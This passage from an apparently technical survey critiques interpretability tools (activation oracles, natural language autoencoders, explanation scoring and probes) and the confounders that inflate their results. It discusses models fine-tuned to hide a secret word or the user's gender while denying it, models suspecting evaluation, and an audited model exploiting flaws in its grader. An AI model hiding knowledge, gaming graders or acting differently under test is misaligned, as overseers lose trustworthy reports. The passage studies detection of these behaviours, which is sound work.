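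The 5 per cent is not a reliable estimate of what guessing would score, because a trained oracle may guess better than an untrained copy. It has learned to give a short, definite answer even when it has little information. Where only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, always guessing it would score 3 to 5 per cent, but guessing a more common answer would score higher. Running the same oracle on a target model that had never learned the facts would measure the guessing rate. Without that figure, the 35 per cent result is fairly convincing and the 14 per cent result less so.

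The target models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of questions that they could answer directly, so their knowledge was brittle. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not represent the facts robustly, which would limit any verbalizer. However, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the target models on the yes-or-no questions, so the activations may have held information that the target models couldn't use to answer them.

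### Secrets and the traces of fine-tuning

Two other tests used models that Cywiński and colleagues built in 2025 to keep secrets. In the first, each of 20 copies of Google's Gemma gives hints for one secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in the copy's fine-tuning data, so the copy has to infer it from examples of the game. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and asked the oracle for the secret word. The oracle answered correctly 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals.

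In the second test, each fine-tuned model answers every user as if they were one particular gender, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. The oracle named the gender correctly 97 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the test prompts for a given model have the same right answer.

Neither test's prompt contains the secret, so reconstructing the prompt wouldn't help the oracle. But the oracle could still have inferred the secret from other information in the activations. Anthropic warns in its summary of the work that oracles might be "too expressive". A target model may represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could make that inference itself. Similarly, it could infer "tree" from leaves and trunks. The oracle would again be relying on a confounder, with the clues in the activations instead of the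 prompt.

Fine-tuning adds another confounder. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. If a model has trained on little but risky financial advice, its activations may show traces of finance even when it processes unrelated text. A tool could do well in tests by picking up these traces and still fail on an ordinary model that has none. The word and gender models were therefore fine-tuned on data that was 90 per cent general chat, to reduce this risk.

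Karvonen and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, with half the training data replaced by chat. They ran each model and its original on the same request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. Subtraction largely removes the prompt's content, which both models share, and leaves what fine-tuning changed. The oracle could still identify a subject such as risky finance, so mixing in chat had not removed the traces of the bad advice.

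An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions scored an average of 2 out of 5, the mark for naming roughly the right subject. This was only slightly better than agents that just talked to the models. Higher marks required noticing that something was wrong with the model, and only one of the six models gave many harmful answers outside its subject. Recognising what a model was fine-tuned on is a much narrower skill than explaining its behaviour. This may be part of the reason why similar tools helped with narrowly fine-tuned models but not with the ordinary behaviour tested in *Would this change your answer?*

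### The same words in a different context

Most people would use an oracle on an ordinary model, whose knowledge the oracle shares. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the publicly released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen in this setting. They warn that an oracle can answer from its own knowledge or by *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the words near the activation and answering from those. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words.

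Their most direct control keeps the words the same and changes the text before them. A typical problem gives a swimming pool's length as 25 metres and its width as 10 metres, while an incomplete version gives only the floor area, 250 square metres. From the target model's reasoning on 25 such pairs, they collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occurred with both versions. A phrase's activations differ between the two versions because they also depend on the earlier text.

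The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing. Text inversion predicts the matching classifications, because an oracle that answers from the phrase alone would have to treat both versions alike.

The failure may also have come from the target model's activations rather than the method used to read them. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for their benchmark in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and they describe the target model as not recognising the gap. If so, its activations may contain no sign that anything is missing. A probe trained to distinguish the two versions using activations from the same phrases would show whether the activations differ.

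An oracle might also pass a same-token test by using earlier words. Activations over "That means we only need to" can carry traces of those words, so the oracle might recover "floor area" from the activations and infer its answer from that. The test rules out only answers based on the selected words.

Jakkli and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested the oracle's explanations of why models sometimes write "Wait" and change course while reasoning. They took cases that the oracle had explained correctly and changed an earlier reasoning step, leaving the words at the probed point unchanged. For instance, in a check that 17 × 23 = 391, they replaced an algebraic identity with a test of the last digit. The oracle's explanation changed accordingly, which rules out a fixed guess. But "units digit" appeared just before the probed words, and in every edited case where the oracle updated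 correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words.

A test that changed the activations directly gave a better result. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target model's activations at a strength too low to change its text noticeably. A language model that read the text found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change, so the signal could hardly have come from the words. Oracles can therefore read at least one kind of subtle artificial signal, though a model's own reasons for changing course may be harder to detect.

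### Removing the activations

The strength of a text-only baseline depends on how much text it gets. Jakkli and colleagues used 181 questions about why a model was about to change course. A language model answered none correctly when given only the probed words, and 51 when also given the user's prompt. An activation can contain information from everything earlier in the text, so a baseline limited to the probed words is too weak.

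About 10 per cent of the oracle's own answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed those that a language model could also give from the preceding text, about 5 per cent of all answers remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. These are the most likely to contain information that came only from the activations, although a better language model might have inferred some of them from the text too. When choosing among four possible reasons, the oracle was correct 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a model that saw only the probed words, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

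Running the oracle without activations tests how much it can answer from its own knowledge. In a case study of facts that the target model knew but withheld, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because its training had made it more likely to answer than an ordinary copy of the model. If the researchers had compared the oracle only with a copy that withheld the facts, they could have mistaken this effect of training for an effect of the activations. The comparison therefore has to include the trained oracle run without activations.

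### Low accuracy can hide a signal

Bauer and colleagues reply that some of the poor results come from how the tests were scored. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "no" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 20 per cent whenever a model is flattering its user and 5 per cent whenever it isn't. It always answers "no", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50 per cent, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On a test for this kind of flattery (sycophancy), Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. (AUC is another name for the AUROC from the cats-and-dogs experiment.)

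This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy, but it doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, because their main result for sycophancy, 0.60, was already an AUC. They compared ten prompts that revealed the user's preference with ten that did not. With so few independent cases, the standard error would be about 0.13, so the result is compatible with chance and, barely, with 0.83.

The text may also have revealed which group each example belonged to. In Jakkli and colleagues' examples, the model chose B whenever it knew the user's preference and A otherwise. Its reasoning supported its choice, so anyone who could tell which answer the reasoning favored could separate the two groups without detecting sycophancy. If Bauer and colleagues' version has the same pattern, their 0.83 shows that the oracle's output helps separate the groups, but not that the oracle detects sycophancy.

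They also argue that the oracle needs activations from more than one token. On a scale of up to 5, its explanations of why a model was about to change course averaged 1.26 with only the last token and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 tokens it matched an ordinary Qwen model that had the full text, and with 50 it scored higher. A longer window also gives the oracle more text to reconstruct, but the ordinary model already had all of that text, so reconstruction alone doesn't explain why the oracle scored higher, though its extra training might.

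A fairer baseline would get the same training, but with the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and got similar performance, but they are too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. Such a baseline is a copy of the target model, so it could compute the same activations itself. If it always matched the oracle, the oracle would add nothing for someone monitoring a model whose full text is available, though the oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a particular piece of information.

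The two groups' results are hard to compare directly. Jakkli and colleagues mostly studied a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and used the oracles as released. Bauer and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version, longer windows and retrained oracles. The groups overlap, since Neel Nanda co-wrote both papers and Karvonen co-wrote the second.

To retrain the oracles, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They tested the new oracles on AObench, a set of 11 tasks they designed to resist text inversion. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance. The new questions produced the largest single increase, although Bauer and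 colleagues call the overall gain in capability marginal.

AObench's tasks vary in how well they resist text inversion. One task is to identify a problem's subject, which an oracle could do by reconstructing a few words. The strongest control is a same-token task. The retrained oracles improved considerably on it, subject to the limits described above.

They also suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if it comes up at least eight times. On the secret-word test, this left only 19 per cent of the cases, but 94 per cent of those answers were right, up from 47 per cent before filtering. Agreement works well here because the oracle has no source for the word other than the activations. It would not help with Mohammad Aziz, since a verbalizer that guesses from his name could answer "Pakistan" all ten times.

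### Descriptions without a question

The wording of a question can suggest an answer, as it did when LIT accepted the shekel as New Zealand's currency. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no specific question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two copies of the target model:

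1. A verbalizer receives one activation and describes it in words.
2. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the descriptions.

The verbalizer initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on another Claude model's summaries of texts. The trained NLAs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

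A description can earn this reward without being true. The reward also doesn't prevent text inversion, since copying the input is one way to make an activation recoverable. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they are too short to copy all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all five of their tests of informativeness. The tests can therefore show that descriptions improve during training, but not that they contain privileged information.

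The descriptions also contain false statements, or *confabulations*. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that didn't. These findings apply only to claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's thinking could be wrong in other ways, and a plausible guess based on the topic might well recur too.

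To test claims about the model's thinking, the researchers changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. NLA descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never voiced the suspicion. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone had apparently triggered it. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged. However, the rewriting also changed the text, so a verbalizer that only recognised exam questions could have produced the same pattern.

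Steering is a stronger control because it can leave the prompt unchanged. When the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, the NLA's explanations mentioned testing more often, and when they subtracted it, less often. This held even on evaluations where the model never said it suspected a test. The result shows that the NLA responds to the concept when researchers add it to the activations, but not whether the concept was there before.

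The researchers also edited descriptions to see how the model's behaviour changed. In one test, Claude's instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and converted the difference back into activations. Adding this difference made odd answers more common, and did so more effectively than adding a random direction. This is good evidence that the concept influenced the model's choice. But it doesn't show that the verbalizer read the concept from the activation, because the edit would have worked just as well if the verbalizer had guessed "reward" from the prompt.

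In an auditing test, agents with an NLA had to discover that a model's odd habits came from exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes named that study. The NLA was not itself trained on the documents, but it began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on them, so the study's name could have come from the NLA's own weights. This matters little to an auditor, who wants to find out what the model knows, but unlike Karvonen and colleagues' design, the test does not rule out shared knowledge as the source of the descriptions. Starting the NLA from a copy that had not been trained on the documents would rule it out.

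### A close but wrong explanation

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* separates how useful NLA descriptions are from how true they are. It measures usefulness by having a judge answer a two-choice question about a text, given that text's description, no description, or the description of a similar text for which the other answer is correct. If one text says that Alice lent Bob a book and the other says that Bob lent Alice one, a description that mentions only the loan doesn't help the judge tell who lent the book in either text.

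The experiment used 658 such pairs. With no description, the judge performed at chance. Let p be the probability it gives the right answer when it has the right description. Then

gain = ln(p / 0.5)

The paper also measures a penalty, how far the wrong description lowers the probability of the right answer. After training, the gain was 0.31 to 0.49 for the three target models, equivalent to a typical p of 68 to 82 per cent. The penalty was larger, at 0.91 to 1.86.

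This difference is partly arithmetic. Each text's description also serves as the wrong description for the other text in the pair. If p is 0.8 for both texts, the wrong description leaves a probability of only 0.2 for the right answer. The gain is then 0.47 and the penalty 0.92, although both come from the same amount of information. The gain also can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, whereas the penalty has no upper limit.

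Comparing with a similar text rules out topic as the explanation. But the answer is still in the text, so a verbalizer that reconstructed the sentence about the book would pass.

A second judge checked the descriptions' claims against the source text. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, between 76 and 93 per cent of the checkable claims were unsupported or contradicted. One description of a passage about the singer Jonn Hart contained several made-up versions of his real name. The same NLAs were still very useful for prediction, helping a judge pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

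Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, but the rate rose in the three models of the later study. A different reward, based on how well the description helps remove noise from the activation, lowered the rate to between 61 and 73 per cent with little change in usefulness. The judge excluded claims about hidden computation and compared the rest only with the text. If the target model had inferred something that the text didn't imply, the judge could count a correct report of it as unsupported.

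### Predicting the effect of a change

Researchers can check explanations of a target model by changing its input and running it again. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added hints such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. They trained models to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Changed and unchanged answers were about equally common, so always predicting "no change" would not score well.

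A Qwen model trained on its own behaviour got 83 per cent of these predictions exactly right, while a Llama model trained to predict Qwen got 58 per cent. When the target was Llama, Llama got 64 per cent and Qwen 57 per cent. In both cases a copy of the target predicted it better than the other model did, so the results cannot be explained by one model being the better predictor overall.

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret this as privileged access to a model's own workings, but the predictor in this test receives only text. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. This advantage comes from shared knowledge and habits and doesn't require any ability to inspect a computation.

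In a second test, which did supply activations, the researchers took an activation from a sentence such as "Rome is the capital of", inserted it while the target model processed "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed. A predictor received the Paris sentence, the inserted activation and its position, and predicted the outcome. The researchers also retrained the predictor from scratch without the activation. This is a stricter control than removing activations from an already trained oracle, because the retrained predictor can learn to make the best use of the remaining inputs.

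| Percentage exactly right | Target: Qwen | Target: Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target, with the activation | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| Copy of the target, retrained without it | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, with the activation | 54.1 | 41.7 |

The activation adds only three or four percentage points. Even without it, a copy of the target does better than the other model does with it, so at least half of the copy's advantage doesn't depend on reading the activation.

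The small drop is surprising, because only the activation identifies the other city as Rome. The insertion position is a likely confounder. The prompt lists possible answers, including "Italy", and the researchers sometimes inserted the activation at that word. In the training data for Llama, insertions at the other sentence's answer nearly always changed the output, so a predictor given only the position could often guess that the answer would change to "Italy".

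## Baselines that never read the explanation or the activations

In that last experiment, the insertion position may have given away answers because of how the researchers built the test items. Chen, whose limit on guessing came up in the theory section, measured how much such accidental clues can give away in tests of automated explanations.

These explanations describe parts of a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations at each token as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Researchers often call these numbers features, but *latents* avoids confusion with features of the data. One latent might be active mainly on feminine pronouns, another on words about going back. An autoencoder can have millions of latents, so researchers have language models write the explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language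 Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed a Llama model 40 short passages in which a latent was active and asked it what the active tokens had in common.

### How a description gets its score

A second language model, the judge, then tests the description. In *simulation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the judge reads the description and a passage and predicts how active the latent is at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations over all tokens.

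*Fuzzing* takes much less compute. The judge reads the description and several passages with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens in each passage fit the description. For a description about positions in American football, the right answer is "yes" when "tight end" is marked and "no" when "about" and "men" are marked in a sentence about coaches. The score is balanced accuracy, so guessing scores one half.

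Paulo and colleagues found a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for real descriptions and 0.51 for random ones, so the judge clearly used the descriptions. But this comparison can't show whether a judge could have answered correctly without them. A judge that trusts a wrong description will answer "no" to almost every item and score about one half, however easy the items would be for a judge that ignored the description.

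### Counting the marks

Chen tested rules that ignore both the description and the words of the passage. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of latents along with their fuzzing results. The sample covered 1,001 stored runs for 500 random latents from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. A run normally has 20 passages in which the latent is active and 5 in which it is not, each 17 tokens long.

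The site's software places the marks differently in the two kinds of passage:

- In an active passage, it marks every token with at least 30 per cent of the passage's highest activation.
- In an inactive passage, it marks n tokens chosen by a random-number generator. It sets n to the average number of tokens with any activation at all in the active passages, rounded up.

Weakly active tokens therefore raise n without being marked, so inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones only 1.9.

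For latent 24047, n is 2. Suppose two tokens in one of its active passages had activations of 10 and 2. Both would count towards n, but only the first would get a mark, because 2 is below the threshold of 3. In the stored run, every active passage has one mark and every inactive passage has two, so someone who answers "yes" to one mark and "no" to two gets all 25 passages right without reading the text.

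Over all 1,001 runs, a rule that answers "no" to passages with exactly n marks and "yes" to the rest has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. The site had stored the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen regenerated the marks with a published version of the site's software. This version reproduced the stored order of the passages in every run, which is good evidence that the inactive passages have the right number of marks.

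The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the rule uses n, which they don't have. So Chen also tried rules that use only the marks.

| Balanced accuracy | GPT-2, first 500 latents | GPT-2, 500 new latents | Gemma, 12 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" if the passage has n marks (told n) | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the run's highest count | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
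| "Yes" if its marks form one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language-model judges | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

Chen found the two rules without n after seeing the first results, then kept them unchanged when testing them on 500 new latents, where both still beat the judges. The result for Gemma is unresolved because it comes from only 27 runs, and the highest-count rule's lead of 0.044 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.134 to 0.171.

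Inferring n from the marks can also fail badly. A rule that took the run's most common count as n scored 0.173 on GPT-2, because most passages are active and the most common count usually comes from them.

### Removing the cues

These results show that the items leak the answers, but not that the judges used the leak. Chen tested this by giving each inactive passage the marks of an active passage of the same length. The marks then have nearly the same distribution in both groups, so by the total variation bound they reveal almost nothing about which passages are active. The count rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. The Llama judge that had produced half of the stored answers scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the original marks, and matching the marks changed its score by only −0.001, so its answers evidently did not depend on the number of marks.

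A second cue comes from how the site cuts its passages. In 91 per cent of the active ones, the highest activation is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. A fuzzing rule that answers "yes" whenever this token is marked scores 0.979. The evidence that the judges use this cue is mixed. Within the same run, Google's Gemini accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. For Llama, the difference was under 4 points and could be due to chance. Passages without a mark there may also be harder to judge, although that should have affected Llama as well.

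Centring also makes simulation easy. Suppose 20 passages each have one active token, always in the middle and always equally strong, and 5 passages have none. Predicting 1 for every middle token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.89. On the real passages, where other tokens are active too, this rule averaged 0.732. Chen's main judge, a commercial model called Jev that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.478.

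For a cleaner test, Chen cut new 64-token windows from web pages for 49 of the latents, placing the highest activation at a random position. The middle-token rule's score dropped to 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it scored higher with the real description for 46 of the 49 latents. A small open Llama model scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that a judge can get its score from the description.

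The new windows were also longer and half of them were random text, so the drop in Jev's score from 0.478 to 0.331 doesn't isolate the effect of the cue. In a further experiment that varied length and centring separately, shorter windows raised Jev's score by 0.084 and centring lowered it by 0.006.

Retraining without descriptions was also a stricter control than shuffling them. Chen trained a small model to do simulation on the website's passages, and it scored 0.526. The same kind of model, trained from the start without descriptions, reached 83 per cent of that score. With shuffled descriptions, the first model kept only 31 per cent, which alone would suggest that it depended heavily on them.

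Some of a simulation score can also come from knowing which passages are active, without locating the active tokens. OpenAI's original test sets list each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order, so it could not have used this shortcut. Chen recommends reporting the part of the correlation that comes from differences within passages. For Jev on the new windows, that part was 0.285 of the total correlation of 0.331.

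### When a score counts as evidence

Chen proposes that researchers publish every score next to the best score that any explanation-free rule, from a set chosen in advance, achieves on the same items. Call that best score S. A judge's score counts as evidence about a description only if

score with the real description > S, and
score with a shuffled description ≤ S.

The stored GPT-2 judges fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev meets both conditions on the new windows. The rule concerns what a reader can conclude from the score alone, so a judge can fail it without having taken the shortcut. The Llama judge, for example, fails on the original marks, but its score hardly changes when the shortcut is removed.

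The second condition is weak when S is high. If S were 0.97, a judge that scored 0.98 with the real description and 0.96 with a shuffled one would pass, even though the description made almost no difference. It is better to remove the cues first, as Chen also recommends, so that S is close to chance.

Researchers often use these scores to compare latents or autoencoders, and a cue that raised every score equally would not change their ranking. Chen did not find that published rankings were wrong. Jev ranked the 49 latents similarly on the website's passages and the new windows, with a rank correlation of 0.732. In one published comparison, a larger autoencoder for Gemma scored 0.03 higher than a smaller one, and matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004.

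Neither result shows that the rankings are free of confounding. In the second test, the Llama judge did not reproduce the larger autoencoder's lead even with the original marks. To check the ranking test, Chen planted a middle-token cue for a random half of the latents, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. The planted cue had raised the scores without changing their order much, so it remains unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering. The level of a score on these items is therefore little evidence about the description, and the effect on rankings is still unknown.

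### Does the probe read the model or the question?

Probes need a similar baseline that uses the question but not the activations. Researchers have trained probes to predict, before a model writes its first word, whether its answer will be correct. Many report accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent, which might suggest that the model internally represents whether it can answer correctly.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, points out a confounder in the usual test questions, which combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends (the *cutoff*). The model gets most of the easy questions right and most of the post-cutoff questions wrong, so "correct" becomes nearly the same label as "before the cutoff". A probe that detects "2025" in the question would then appear to detect knowledge.

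To break this link, Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, adds obscure older questions, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answers were probably in the training data, but a small model often gets them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62 per cent of the 143 well-known older questions, 33 per cent of the 153 obscure older ones and 19 per cent of the 488 recent ones.

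Whether the obscure questions help depends on the model. Llama 3.2 3B answered three quarters of them correctly, but only one of the 488 recent questions. A rule that predicts "correct" for every older question and "wrong" for every recent one would be right 93 per cent of the time, and the probe's accuracy was 94 per cent. Training and scoring the probe on older questions only, which Kazei also did, is a more reliable test.

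Even then, other properties of a question may predict whether the model will get it right. Kazei therefore trained four classifiers on the prompt alone. One used the frequencies of words and word pairs, and another used simple measurements such as length, year and number of capitalised words. A third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the question's category (well known, obscure or recent). The table compares the best of the four with the probe for Qwen.

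| Percentage correct | Always the commoner answer | Best prompt-only classifier | Probe | Gain over prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, older questions | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure questions | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, recent questions | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 | +9.6 |

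On the older questions, the probe beats constant guessing by 32 percentage points, but a classifier that never sees the activations gets 29 of those points. The remaining 3 points are within the variation between test folds. The probe also has a slight advantage because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers. With randomly permuted labels, picking the best layer still produced an average gain of 0.6 points.

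The activations add more when the task is to predict whether Qwen will refuse or give a wrong answer. All 147 refusals were to recent questions, so the date of the event can't explain the result in the last row. But nearly all the refusals began with "As", usually in "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe reads the final layer just before the model picks its first word, so it may detect that word rather than any awareness of ignorance. When Kazei made Qwen start with "As" on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, Qwen refused 37 per cent of them. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction produced refusals in 30 per cent, no more than supplying the word did.

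These margins also depend on the grader. Qwen first graded its own answers. When a stricter model with web search graded them instead, the probe's lead over the word-frequency classifier fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusals and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness. A later automated check flagged 22 of the 400 newest questions as having wrong reference answers or false premises.

On two standard sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while Qwen's beat it by only 4.4 and 9.6. These comparisons used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Llama refuses often, and refusals count as incorrect, but its probe still led by 20.8 and 17.7 points when they were left out. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, because the probe on a Qwen model larger than Llama led by only 5.8 points on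 PopQA.

Llama's activations clearly contain information that these classifiers miss, but that information need not be about Llama itself. Kazei acknowledges that the classifiers probably underestimate how much can be predicted from the text. For example, a word-frequency classifier cannot tell whether a name absent from its training data belongs to someone famous, and models tend to have learned more about famous people. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, probes trained on other models' activations, which should also contain information about fame. It also cites earlier work in which a predictor trained on past answers from several models did about as well as probes built for a single model.

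### Random labels as a control

An earlier control keeps the activations and replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Such a probe could simply recognise each word and memorise its usual part of speech. To measure this ability, they built a *control task*:

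1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might become a preposition.
2. Use that label wherever the word occurs, whatever the context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels. It can do well only by recognising words and memorising their labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because that probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Shrinking the extra layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only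 0.1 points.

Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer held no better information about grammar.

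A control task measures how easily a probe can learn arbitrary labels from the activations, while Kazei's prompt-only baseline measures how well the prompt predicts the real labels. If each ConfabQA question had its own random label, the probe could not predict the labels of new questions, so its selectivity would look high even if it used only the year to predict the real labels. The prompt-only baseline would reveal that confounder. But a flexible probe might recover the prompt from the activations and combine its details in ways a simple classifier cannot. The probe would then beat the baseline, and the activations would seem to add information that was already in the prompt.

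*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. The activations encode which word is present, so the score depends on them as well. The paper's own probe scored 74 per cent on the control, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the other way. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to control tasks that measures how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations. This takes into account how hard the labels are to learn as well as the final accuracy.

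When researchers already suspect a particular confounder, they can design a control specifically for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success on a task. Activations from earlier steps led to success more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. Unlike the shuffle in PersonaQA, this keeps position informative while breaking the link between the labels and everything else. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so they were using information beyond position.

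## Explanations that carry the hidden feature themselves

In the tests that Chen examined, accidental patterns in how the items were built revealed the answers. An explanation can also reveal the hidden feature if its form depends on that feature, because anyone who learns how the two correspond can infer the feature from the explanation alone.

Some methods explain a prediction by picking out the few inputs that matter for it. A *selector* network receives all the inputs and hides most of them, and a *predictor* network predicts the answer from the rest, which serve as the explanation. The two networks train together, with a reward for correct predictions and a small penalty for each visible input. But the predictor also receives the pattern of hidden inputs, called the *mask*, and the selector can use this pattern to pass it information.

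Suppose an ice-cream stand makes sales on every warm day and on no cold day, and 70 per cent of days are warm. The predictor's inputs are the temperature (warm or cold) and the day of the week, which doesn't affect sales. When an input is hidden, the predictor receives a blank in its place.

| Strategy | Visible on warm days | Visible on cold days | Inputs shown per day | Days on which temperature looks unimportant |
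|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | temperature | temperature | 1 | 0% |
| Blank means "warm" | nothing | temperature | 0.3 | 70% |
| Weekday means "cold" | nothing | weekday | 0.3 | 100% |

All three strategies allow perfect predictions, so training favours the two coded ones because they show fewer inputs. With either code, the explanation for a warm day lists no important inputs, although the temperature determined the sales.

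In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a method called L2X on images of handwritten digits and let its selector show the predictor only one pixel per image. The predictor still identified the digit with 96 per cent accuracy. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose, since one pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits.

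Suppose a selector, which chooses the inputs to show, is trained together with a predictor, which sees only those inputs. If the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution provably never shows more than one input. It can also provably leave out features that only decide which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart injury might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of dying. Showing the heart scan already reveals that the blood test was abnormal, so the selector never needs to show the blood test.

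### How often an important feature can disappear

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, extended these results to any *switch feature*, which affects the output only through which of several ranges its value falls in. They proved that some selector and predictor achieve a lower training loss than the intended pair while hiding the switch feature whenever its value is in the most common range. An important feature can therefore be missing from the explanation at least as often as that range occurs. This is 70 per cent of days for the ice-cream stand, and 50 per cent of cases for a feature equally often positive and negative.

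The proof shows that such solutions exist, but training may find a different solution instead. The weekday code shows that the figure isn't a maximum.

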